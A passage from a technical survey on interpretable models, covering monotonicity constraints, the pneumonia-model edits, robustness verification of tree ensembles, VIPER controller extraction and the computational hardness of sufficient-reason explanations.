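Neural networks can have the same guarantee if their designers build it in. A popular alternative is to add a penalty during training wherever the function falls. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) rejects this for its additive model of insurance claims, because training balances the penalty against other aims and may leave places where the function still falls. It uses lattices instead for the terms whose direction is known.

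*Physically Constrained Federated Additive Models for O-RAN SLA-Risk Prediction* (2026) has another solution, for predicting when a mobile network will miss its agreed service level. Each constrained curve consists of straight segments between 16 points. Training may choose any numbers $\theta_q$, but the rise from one point to the next is

$$\delta_q=\log(1+e^{\theta_q})>0$$

so no choice of $\theta_q$ can produce a falling curve. Features whose direction nobody knows get an ordinary small neural network each.

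The oldest way to make a non-additive network monotonic is to allow only positive weights. If no weight is negative and no nonlinear step ever falls, the output can't fall when an input rises. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains that the usual nonlinear steps are convex, meaning they never get less steep, so a network with only positive weights is convex too and can't fit a risk that climbs steeply and then levels off. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) remove this limit by adding other kinds of nonlinear step, and their design also lets designers leave some features unconstrained.

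Some monotonicity constraints follow from logic. The probability that a patient has had an event by a given time cannot fall over time, because anyone who has had the event by day 30 has also had it by day 60. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) predicts this probability using a network whose weights are squared and therefore never negative. Most monotonicity constraints do not follow from logic, so somebody has to decide whether they are right.

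### Monotonicity as an ethical rule

In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) propose such rules on the ethical grounds that a model shouldn't penalise people for good attributes and, other things being equal, should favour the less fortunate. Deontological ethics is based on duties rather than consequences.

Their first example predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grades and their score on the LSAT, the admission test. A neural network trained on 19,064 cases with only these two features still predicted that students with an LSAT score of 15 were more likely to pass with a grade average of 2.7 than with one of 3.5. In data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card users, an unconstrained additive model predicted a lower risk of default for people five or six months behind on a bill than for people two or three months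 behind. Only 122 training cases were three or more months overdue, so the model had fitted noise.

Wang and Gupta then trained additive models with and without constraints. The third dataset contains 619,327 projects for which American teachers sought donations. The constraints for this dataset favour poorer schools and projects that reach more students. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random successful project above a random unsuccessful one.

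| Data | Features | Constrained features | Test score without constraints | Test score with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 2 | 2 | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit cards | 2 | 1 | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit cards | 24 | 6 | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| School projects | 2 | 2 | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| School projects | 28 | 2 | 0.746 | 0.746 |

The constraints hardly reduce accuracy in four of the five comparisons. Wang and Gupta attribute the drop in the other to chance, because accuracy on the training data hardly changed. They may be right, but the drop amounts to about 70 of the 6,000 people in the test set, which seems a lot for chance alone.

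Such a rule can limit the gap between groups, though, like the lender's proof about ethnicity, it doesn't make them equal. Suppose a college's model never scores a poorer applicant below a richer one with the same number of hours of extracurricular activities. If half of the richer applicants but only a fifth of the poorer ones do more than ten hours a week, a model that admits exactly those applicants obeys the rule and still admits richer applicants at 2.5 times the rate. Wang and Gupta prove that, for scores that are never negative, the average for the richer group is at most $C$ times the average for the poorer group, where $C$ is the largest ratio of the richer group's share to the poorer group's share at any value of the other features. In this example $C$ is $0.5/0.2=2.5$, so the gap can't be any larger.

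The constraints hold for any population the model is used on, which is an advantage over statistical measures of fairness. But they apply only to features with a natural order. Wang and Gupta note that the method can't be used directly on addresses, photographs or voice recordings.

### Repairing a curve after training

If a finished additive model breaks a monotonicity rule, designers can fix it without retraining by using isotonic regression, which replaces the feature's curve with the closest monotonic one. For a curve that should never decrease, the method goes through the bins in order. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. If that average is lower than the value before it, the method merges that bin too.

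Suppose that four successive age bins have the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, with 300 patients in the second bin and 100 in each of the others. The second and third values are in the wrong order, and their weighted average is

$$\frac{300\times0.4+100\times0.2}{400}=0.35$$

The repaired curve is 0.1, 0.35, 0.35, 0.5. Of all rising curves, it has the smallest weighted sum of squared changes.

Nori and colleagues used this on a model of pneumonia deaths. Their privacy method adds random noise during training, and with strong privacy protection the noise made the model predict a considerably lower risk for 80-year-olds than for people aged 77 or 82. Isotonic regression removed the dip. It needed only the curve and the bin counts, which were already public, so it caused no further loss of privacy.

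The repaired curve alone proves that the model is monotonic in a feature, just as an originally monotonic curve would, provided the feature doesn't also appear in a pairwise grid. The repair flattens real dips as readily as false ones, so someone has to decide where a rising curve is appropriate.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, an editing tool that lets users apply isotonic regression to part of a curve. A physician used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, trained on data from 26,564 patients. Both very slow and very fast breathing are warning signs, so the physician required a rising curve only from 7 to 40 breaths a minute above normal for the child's age. The physician rejected a straight line, which would also have removed the dips in that range, because it would have erased a plateau at moderately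 fast breathing. Breathing at that rate often comes from asthma or bronchiolitis rather than sepsis.

Opaque models have no curve to repair, so Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024), in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, widen each prediction into an interval, using a separate set of cases to set its width. They prove that, with a stated probability, some approximately monotonic function fits inside the intervals. This guarantee is much weaker than a repaired curve, because users get a range for each patient and the model's own predictions may still not be monotonic.

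### The pneumonia model

The best-known case of editing dates from the mid-1990s, when a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. Other models consisted of readable rules, and one of these learned from one of the datasets that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

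Caruana and colleagues explain that the pattern was real. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had made their risk look low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected that, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they gave up on the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received more intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, a simpler additive model in which every term is a straight line. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the weight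 and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise terms on 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. It was slightly more accurate than the ensembles of trees they compared it with. The old pattern was immediately visible in the graph of the asthma term. They described editing the term either by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

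The other graphs showed more problems, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s because the rule-based system had no rules about them. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, Caruana adds heart disease and says that the old neural network had probably learned these patterns too.

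If the asthma term is zero and no grid contains asthma, the asthma entry in a patient's record cannot affect the prediction. Predictions for asthmatic patients may still be wrong, because the model also uses wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are more common in people with asthma, and the term for chronic lung disease still lowers the predicted risk. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could make these predictions worse, because the remaining terms would change to absorb some of asthma's effect.

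Neither the formula nor the data is enough to determine what the asthma term should be. The data record how asthmatic patients fared with intensive care, but the hospital needs to know how they would fare without it. Wang and colleagues edited the same model with a physician and set the term to zero. They call this conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk, and say that further experiments are needed.

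Whether the original term is an error depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) points out that the unedited model suits health insurers. They want to know how many patients will die under the care patients actually get, and asthmatic patients do die less often under that care.

Other edits are matters of judgement too. The predicted risk dropped sharply above the age of 100, either because there were so few patients or because people who live that long are unusually robust. Wang and colleagues raised the predicted risk to the level of slightly younger patients. This affected 28 patients in their sample. The edited model wrongly classed two more of them as likely to die, and the tool showed that a disproportionate number of the 28 were women. When editing the sepsis model, the physician repeatedly chose changes that would cause more false alarms, to avoid missing a sick child. Wang and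 colleagues say they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because false alarms do more harm there.

They also asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model of loan repayment. The model predicted that people with almost no debt were slightly less likely to repay than people with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, and one explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." A third kept it, and a fourth was uncomfortable changing it before talking to finance experts.

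## Decision trees and rules: guarantees by checking every case

Every input to a decision tree follows one path to one leaf. A tree with 20 leaves can therefore give at most 20 different answers, and a person can prove something about it by checking the leaves one at a time.

Take an invented tree for loans, with income and debt in thousands. It rejects applicants whose income is below 30. It rejects the rest if their debt exceeds 10, and otherwise approves them. The tests on the path to a leaf define a box of inputs, which is one interval for each feature:

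| Leaf | Income | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | below 30 | any | reject |
| High debt | 30 or more | above 10 | reject |
| Approved | 30 or more | 10 or less | approve |

The boxes don't overlap, and together they cover every possible input. To prove that the tree never approves anyone with a debt above 15, we only need to check the one leaf that approves, and its box ends at a debt of 10.

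We can check whether the tree is monotonic in income by comparing pairs of leaves. A higher income could turn an approval into a rejection only if raising income alone could move someone from the approved leaf to a rejected one. This can't happen here, because the low-income leaf covers only lower incomes and the high-debt leaf shares no debt values with the approved leaf. A tree with 1,000 leaves has just under a million ordered pairs, which a computer can check quickly.

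Rule lists work in much the same way. Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrest is short enough to check by hand. Suppose we require that an increase in age alone never changes a prediction from "no arrest" to "arrest". The list fails this requirement. For a woman with three prior offences, it predicts no arrest at 20 but an arrest at 22, because the rule for ages 18 to 20 covers only men and the rule about two or three prior offences starts at 21. This failure is easy to miss when reading the list, even though every rule is clear.

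### The smallest change that alters a decision

The boxes also show how far an input must move before the decision changes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, give a method for computing this exactly. For an input $x$ and a leaf whose box has the interval $(l_j,r_j]$ for feature $j$, the change needed in that feature is

$$\delta_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } l_j<x_j\le r_j\\ x_j-r_j & \text{if } x_j>r_j\\ l_j-x_j & \text{if } x_j\le l_j\end{cases}$$

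All the features may change at once, so the distance to the leaf is the largest of these numbers. The distance to the nearest leaf with a different decision is then

$$r^*=\min_{\text{leaves with another decision}}\ \max_j\ \delta_j$$

The tree approves a loan for an applicant with an income of 34 and a debt of 3. Their income would have to fall below 30 to reach the low-income leaf, or their debt would have to rise above 10 to reach the high-debt leaf. So changing each input by up to 4 units cannot alter the approval.

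The program visits each node once and updates a single interval there, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree. Proving pointwise robustness therefore takes very little computation for a single tree, though it is very hard for image networks. Someone still has to decide how to compare changes in different features, since 4 units of income and 4 years of age are not equivalent. Chen and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1.

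### Why combining trees makes verification hard

The output of an ensemble depends on which leaf the input reaches in every tree. With 100 trees of 64 leaves each, there are $64^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{180}$. Most are impossible because their leaves' boxes don't all overlap, but a program has to determine which ones.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input gets a positive score from an ensemble of decision trees. Anyone can check a proposed input quickly by running the ensemble on it. But a quick method for deciding whether such an input exists, if it worked for all ensembles, would also yield quick methods for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Quick" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether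 such methods exist is the open question known as P versus NP.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into an ensemble. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. For a puzzle with 13 clauses, Kantchelian and colleagues build 13 trees, one per clause. Each tree tests its clause's three letters and outputs −13 if the clause is false and +1 if it is true. If all the clauses hold, the ensemble's score is 13. If any clause fails, the score is at most $12-13=-1$. An input with a positive score therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that always verified ensembles quickly could be used to solve all such puzzles quickly.

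Checking a sum of trees can be hard even when each tree has a single test. Such a sum is an additive model without pairs, so if each feature may change by a fixed amount, a program can find the worst value of each term separately. But if the limit applies to the total change, for example at most 10 across all features, the program must choose how to divide that total among the features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, prove that this problem is NP-complete too, because it is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items under a weight limit. For one tree of any depth, checking takes linear time under either kind of limit.

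These results are about the worst case, and many real ensembles are easier. Kumar's was quick to verify, probably because it had only four features. Chen and colleagues show that for $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, exact verification takes time of order

$$\min\{\,n^K,\ (2Kn)^d\,\}$$

The second expression is only a modest power of the ensemble's size when the number of features is small and fixed, but neither expression is useful in practice when there are hundreds of features.

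### Searching for compatible leaves

Chen and colleagues get this result by treating verification as a search for leaves, each from a different tree, that one input can reach together. If every two leaves in a set have overlapping boxes, a single input can reach them all. For each feature, the interval that starts last must overlap the interval that ends first, so the values they share lie in all the other intervals too. Together, the shared values for all the features form a box that lies inside every leaf's box.

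If the program draws a line between every two compatible leaves, the possible combinations are the groups of $K$ leaves, one from each tree, in which every leaf is connected to every other (called cliques). The ensemble's decision can change if some clique within the allowed range has a total score on the other side of the threshold.

For large ensembles this search takes too long, but bounding the worst-case score is feasible. The simplest bound adds up the scores of the worst reachable leaf in each tree, even if no single input could reach all of those leaves. If even this total leaves the decision unchanged, the decision is proved robust; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

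Suppose that two trees score the applicant with an income of 34, and that a positive total means approval. The first tree gives −1 for incomes below 32 and +2 otherwise, and the second gives −1 for incomes above 36 and +2 otherwise, so the applicant scores 4. If their income may change by up to 4, either tree could output −1, so the simple bound is −2 and the proof fails. But no income is both below 32 and above 36. The program can merge the two trees and list only the compatible pairs of leaves. The worst total is then $-1+2=1$, which proves that the applicant is approved for every income in that range.

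The full method merges trees in small groups, then merges the groups, and can stop at any point with a valid bound. Chen and colleagues compared it with Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method on nine tasks. For ordinary boosted ensembles, the largest change they could prove harmless averaged 66% to 100% of the true limit, depending on the task. On the slowest task, the exact method took 68 minutes per case, while Chen and colleagues' method took 1.3 seconds and reached 79% of the limit.

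Verification time also depends on how the ensemble is trained. In the experiments in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), exact verification time grew exponentially with ensemble size, and random forests took about ten times as long to verify as boosted trees. It is unclear how much of that difference came from the depth and number of the trees.

### Ensembles trained to be easy to check

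*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) avoids the hard cases by changing the training. Its ensembles decide by majority vote. Suppose an attacker can change each feature by at most 2, and one tree tests whether a feature is above 10 while another tests whether the same feature is above 12. For an input of 11, the attacker can flip the first test by lowering the value or the second by raising it, but not both. Because of conflicts like this, a verifier has to search through combinations.

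If the thresholds are 12 and 17 instead, no input is within 2 of both, so the attacker can use that feature against only one of the trees. Calzavara and colleagues require that whenever two trees test the same feature, their thresholds differ by more than twice the largest allowed change. Attacks on different trees then use different features and don't interfere with each other. The program computes the smallest change that flips each tree, sorts the results, and checks whether the attacker is allowed enough change to flip the majority of trees that are easiest to flip. Apart from the sorting, the running time is linear in the total number of nodes.

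To train such an ensemble, the program first grows an ordinary random forest with more trees than it needs. It then picks trees one by one, giving priority to those with the fewest conflicts, and pushes thresholds apart where they are too close. Selection alone would not have worked, because every pair of trees in the forests tested broke the rule.

The table gives their results for 101 trees at the largest change they tested for each dataset. A prediction is robust if it is correct and no allowed change can alter it.

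| Task | Accuracy, ordinary forest | Accuracy, restricted | Robust, ordinary forest | Robust, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts or dresses | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Handwritten 2s or 6s | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Malware | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

On the two image tasks, the restriction lowers accuracy only slightly and makes the predictions far more robust. On malware and spam, it lowers accuracy by nine or ten points, and on spam it barely improves robustness. Smaller allowed changes restrict the thresholds less. At the smallest change tested, accuracy falls by only three points on spam but still by nine on malware.

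The table gives ranges for the ordinary forests because a standard verifier could not settle every case. On the handwritten digits, it took about four hours and left 190 of about 4,200 test images undecided. With ten minutes per image, it still left 166 undecided. The new method checked the restricted ensemble on all the images in 129 seconds. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted trees, which add up scores instead of voting.

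The shortcut works only for small changes around a given input. Kumar's rule about deep groundwater lets the other three features take any value, so one feature could cross thresholds in many trees at once and make the trees interfere again. With 101 trees, these ensembles are also still hard to understand.

### VIPER: fitting a tree to a network's decisions

A loan decision stands alone, but a controller acts again and again, and each action affects the next input. Researchers usually train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts the controller to earn more reward. This works well with neural networks and badly with trees. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a network first and then fit a tree to its decisions. Their method, VIPER, has five steps:

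1. Train a neural network until it controls the system well. This network is the teacher. It also supplies $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$.
2. Run the system under the teacher's control and record each state with the action that the teacher chose.
3. Give each recorded state the weight $V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected reward if the teacher acts. The weight is what the worst possible action would cost.
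4. Draw a sample of the states in proportion to their weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
5. Run the system under the tree's control, label the states it reaches with the teacher's choices, add them to the data, and return to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

Running the tree itself is important because its small mistakes lead to states that the teacher would never have reached, and the tree needs examples of how to recover from them. The weights keep the tree small. In the video game Pong, the paddle's movement hardly matters while the ball is far away, but a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses the point. A tree fitted with the weights needed 769 nodes to play perfectly, compared with 7,967 for one fitted without them.

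Bastani and colleagues proved a different property in each of three settings. For the 769-node Pong tree, they proved robustness by taking five random states and computing how far the inputs could change before the tree chose another action. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state. Reluplex, a verification tool for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states for a comparable network, and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The robustness result covers single moves and doesn't prove that the tree wins.

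The proof for a toy version of Pong goes much further. A wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses only by missing the ball. A tree with 31 nodes had played perfectly in tests. To prove that it never loses, Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. Repeating this argument would cover a game of any length. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth, and the ball gets past it. The proof succeeded when they either added one test at the top of the tree or made the paddle slightly longer. Each check took less than five seconds.

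In the last setting, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole returns to its balanced position after a small disturbance. The standard method is to find a Lyapunov function, which, like stored energy, is zero at the balanced position, positive elsewhere, and always falling. The network's controller kept the pole up but was not stable, so they used a classical control method as the teacher. The resulting tree had three nodes, with a linear formula in each of its two leaves. The proof took 3.9 seconds and covers starting states in which position, speed, angle and angular speed are all within 0.03 of balance. It uses an approximation of the physics and concerns only the leaf that contains the balanced position, so it is a proof about one linear formula.

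All three trees take symbolic quantities as input, such as the position and speed of the ball. In Atari Pong, a separate program extracts these from the picture, and the proof doesn't cover errors in that program. The proofs for the toy game and the pole also need equations for how the system responds to each action. Bastani and colleagues had no such equations for Atari Pong, so they could prove only robustness there. They also fitted a tree of 9,757 nodes that made a simulated two-legged robot run almost as well as the network did, but they report no proof about it.

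### How far later controllers scale

Bastani and colleagues also proved, using a linear approximation of the physics, that a three-node tree keeps the pole up for ten steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ten-step guarantee can be weak. Its verifier starts with a box that contains all possible starting states and cuts it along the boundaries of the tree's leaves, so that the tree takes a single action throughout each piece. It applies the equations of motion to every piece, encloses each result in a new box, and repeats. Because the new boxes are slightly too large, the verifier can raise false alarms, but a verdict of "safe" is a proof.

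König and colleagues tested six controllers with nearly perfect average scores, including three decision trees made with VIPER. All six passed the safety check for ten steps, but none could be proved safe for 200. Two of the VIPER trees had actual failures. One of these failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so an ordinary test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly have missed the failures.

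VESPA then trains the tree further, starting half of the practice runs in regions that lead to failures. This raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. No controller reached 200 steps, mostly because the boxes multiplied until the computer ran out of memory. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The method did better on a simpler task, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, it produced a tree that provably reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position. Further training without the failure regions achieved this in 46 runs, so part of the gain came from training and checking again.

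Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, try to verify a much larger system, in which drones exchange messages while looking for targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Farooq and Iqbal fit a tree with about 1,800 internal nodes to each drone's network and pass the trees to a model checker, a program that computes the probability of events such as collisions. This took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. For five drones, the computed probability of a collision was 0.3%, below their limit of 1%.

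That figure is an estimate, because the model checker treats the neighbouring drones statistically, and Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that its errors are always on the safe side. They also mean to fly the networks rather than the trees. A tree disagrees with its network in 2.1% of cases, and over 200 steps the worst-case bound on the network's collision probability is

$$0.003+200\times0.021\approx4.2$$

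A probability can never exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. Farooq and Iqbal instead simulated the networks, which collided in 0.2% of 10,000 runs. This is good evidence, but it comes from a test rather than a guarantee. VIPER avoids this problem by using the tree itself as the controller.

A readable controller can also be a short program. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short Python programs that control the rolling of hot steel. At each pass through the rollers, a program chooses how much to flatten the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. An automated audit proved key safety properties for all 174 programs, taking a median of 0.05 seconds per program. These properties cover the actions a program chooses, not the forces that result. In 81 simulated jobs, the best program exceeded the limits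 on force or torque 13 times, while a simple hand-written one did so 4 times. The best program also stalled under unusual operating conditions, which it could do without violating any of the properties because none required it to make progress.

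## When an interpretable model is still hard to explain

A bank that uses a decision tree can show a rejected applicant the path that led to the rejection. The applicant may still ask which of the facts on that path mattered. Answering that question requires a small proof. Even for some models that people consider interpretable, nobody knows a method that always finds the answer quickly.

### Sufficient reasons

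A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a set of feature values that fixes the model's output whatever values the other features take. For an input $v$ and a set of features $S$, this means

$$\forall x:\quad (x_i=v_i\ \text{ for all } i\in S)\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(v)$$

The set must also be minimal, so that dropping any feature would break the guarantee. The guarantee covers every input that shares the listed values. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) describes such a set as an answer to the question "Why?". The minimal sets that Kumar computed for the earthquake ensemble were sufficient reasons.

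Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, analyse a small textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a message. It has four paths:

| Length | Thread | Author | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | not tested | not tested | skips |
| short | new | not tested | reads |
| short | follow-up | known | reads |
| short | follow-up | unknown | skips |

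A short message from a known author in a follow-up thread takes a path that tests all three features and ends in "reads". We can find a sufficient reason for this prediction by comparing the path with each path that ends in "skips" and listing the features that separate them. Only length separates it from the first path, and only the author separates it from the last. A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each list, so here it consists of length and author. The thread is unnecessary because the tree predicts "reads" for any short message from a known author.

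For larger trees, a program starts with all the features on the path and tries to remove them one at a time. It keeps a removal if every list still has a feature left. The running time is at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features, so this is quick even for big trees.

One decision can have several sufficient reasons. Rudin's rule list predicts no arrest for a 30-year-old woman with no prior offences. Her lack of prior offences, together with either her age or her sex, is enough to fix that prediction. Prior offences appear in both reasons because changing them alone could change the prediction. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove the general result in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that a feature belongs to every sufficient reason exactly when changing that feature alone can alter the output.

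A single decision can have very many reasons, even when the model is very simple. Suppose a model answers yes if at least ten of twenty conditions hold, and all twenty hold for some applicant. Any ten of them form a sufficient reason, so the decision has 184,756 such reasons.

### Redundant tests in decision trees

Izza and colleagues looked for unnecessary tests like the one on the thread. They trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, ITI and Interpretable AI. The second is meant to produce interpretable trees, and they limited it to six tests per path. On average, 32.1% of the paths in its trees tested at least one feature that the prediction didn't need, compared with 46.9% for ITI. These redundant paths covered 20.1% of all possible inputs for Interpretable AI and 37.7% for ITI. Depending on the dataset, between 16% and 65% of the features on a redundant path were typically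 unnecessary.

Removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the first program and 0.29 seconds for the second. Izza and colleagues also found redundant paths in all 24 example trees they examined from textbooks and surveys.

Better training can't always keep unnecessary tests out of a decision tree's paths. For example, a function might answer yes if at least one of ten conditions holds. A tree that computes this function exactly must have a path with nine failed tests followed by a success, whatever order it tests the conditions in, even though the last condition alone is enough for a yes. Izza and colleagues prove that every such tree has a path of this kind, however many conditions there are.

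The most extreme figures come from deep trees, such as one for thyroid data in which a path with 40 tests had sufficient reasons of only five or six features. Some of this difference probably comes from repeated tests of the same feature, which a reader could merge without any proof.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, if "interpretable" means having short explanations, and that trees therefore need explaining like other models. Marques-Silva calls intrinsic interpretability a myth and extends the criticism to rule lists.

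Redundant tests can mislead readers as well as make an explanation longer. One of the published trees, produced by a program designed to find small, optimal trees, predicts reoffending from prior offences, age and juvenile crimes. It predicts that a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend. The sufficient reason is that the person is 25 or younger and has two or three prior offences, and the tree would make the same prediction if they had juvenile crimes. But the path also includes the test "no juvenile crimes", so a reader might think that a clean juvenile record counted against this person.

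Still, the conclusion depends on equating interpretability with short explanations, and a short path with a redundant test may serve a reader well. With at most six tests on a path, removing one or two saves little effort. The path also contains information that the sufficient reason leaves out. In the tree about messages, the path shows that the author matters only in follow-up threads. Someone who is told only "short, and from a known author" might wrongly expect the author to matter in new threads too. If the criterion is whether a person can predict the effect of a change, as Weld and Bansal propose, the whole tree is more useful than the path or the sufficient reason. Experiments with users are needed to find out whether shorter reasons lead to better decisions.

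Redundancy does not invalidate proofs about the tree. Each leaf's box is still correct, and checking the leaves one at a time still works.

Sufficient reasons can be longer than necessary because they must hold even for combinations of values that never occur. For the telephone company's customers, a reason might have to include the monthly charge only to rule out impossible totals. Izza and colleagues describe a logical encoding that can exclude impossible combinations if someone writes them down as rules.

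### One decision or the whole model

Bassan and colleagues call a model interpretable with respect to a question if a program can always answer that question quickly. This definition does not cover whether people would understand the answer. In this section, a question is hard if a method that always answered it quickly would also solve every NP-complete problem quickly, including the verification of tree ensembles.

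Their 2024 paper compares two tasks for models with yes-or-no features. The first is to find the smallest sufficient reason for one decision. The second is to find the smallest set of features that determines the output for every input, that is, the features the model depends on.

For a linear model, the first task is easy, and the same arithmetic works for the invented additive model of a patient's risk of dying. Suppose the model flags patients whose predicted risk is at least 50%, which means log-odds of at least zero. One patient has an age term of 1.5, an oxygen term of 2 and a breathing term of 0.2, so the log-odds are $-3+3.7=0.7$. Letting a feature take any value could lower the log-odds by up to 0.2 for breathing rate, 1.5 for age and 2 for oxygen. A program frees the features one at a time, starting with the one that could lower the total least, and stops before the total could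 drop below zero. Here it can free only the breathing rate, so age and oxygen form the smallest sufficient reason.

The second task is hard for linear models. Suppose a lender gives 14, 10, 6 and 1 points for four conditions and approves applicants with at least 16 points. The one-point condition can change a decision only if the other three add up to exactly 15. Their possible totals are 0, 6, 10, 14, 16, 20, 24 and 30, so it never does, even though it has a weight in the formula. With four conditions, anyone can check this by hand. With many conditions and large weights, the check becomes the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a given total and is NP-complete.

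The reverse is true for decision trees. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for one decision is hard because there may be exponentially many sets to consider, although finding a minimal one is quick, as in the tree about messages. Finding the features that the whole tree depends on is easy. Bassan and colleagues prove that only one minimal set of these features exists, so a program can try dropping features in any order and always reach the same set. It checks each removal by comparing pairs of leaves.

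### Additive models and the type of input

For additive models without pairs, the difficulty also depends on what values the features can take. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) distinguishes features with a short list of possible values, such as blood group, from features that can be any number in a range.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason requires knowing the highest and lowest values of each term. If a feature has only a few possible values, a program can try them all, whatever kind of function the term is. If the feature is continuous and the term is a spline (a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces), the program can calculate the extremes from the formula. But if the term is a neural network, finding its extremes over a continuous range is hard, and so is finding the smallest sufficient reason. The same is true of finding the smallest number of features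 that must change to alter the decision.

Bassan and colleagues group EBMs with neural networks as models whose explanations are hard to compute. This can't apply to the usual EBMs, because a program can read the highest and lowest entries from each feature's table of bins. Bassan and colleagues themselves recommend sorting values into bins to make explanations easier to compute.

The pattern reverses when the question is whether a feature ever affects the decision. This is hard to determine even for splines when features take listed values, for the same reason as in the lender's points score, but easy for splines when values are continuous. If the lender's other conditions could earn any number of points, a total of 15.5 would be possible, and the one extra point would decide the case. A continuous feature is therefore irrelevant only if its curve is flat, which a program can check from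 the formula.

If the features are independent, a feature's exact SHAP value for the log-odds is its term minus the average of that term. But computing exact SHAP values for the yes-or-no decision, which applies a cutoff to the log-odds, is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Rounding the model's weights to small whole numbers makes this computation feasible if each feature's possible values are listed.

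These results don't cover models with pair terms, which Bassan and colleagues leave for later work. Pair terms can make even two-valued features hard to deal with, just as they complicate the search for a model's exact range.

### Combining two or three models

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, study ensembles, in which several models vote. Two linear models are enough to make explanation hard. Suppose an applicant earns a set number of points for each condition met. One model accepts totals of at least $T$, and the other accepts totals of at most $T$. If the ensemble accepts only when both models do, it accepts exactly the applicants whose total is $T$. Each model is easy to read, but determining whether the ensemble ever accepts anyone means solving the subset-sum problem.

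A few decision trees are much easier to deal with, because a program can merge them into one. Three trees with 20 leaves each merge into a single tree with at most 8,000 leaves, which a computer can check quickly.

The table gives the results for yes-or-no decisions. "A few trees" means a small, fixed number.

| Question | One linear model | One tree | A few trees | Two linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
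| Do these feature values fix the output? | quick | quick | quick | hard |
| What is the smallest set of features whose change could alter the output? | quick | quick | quick | hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | quick | hard | hard | hard |
| What are the exact SHAP values? | hard | quick | quick | hard |

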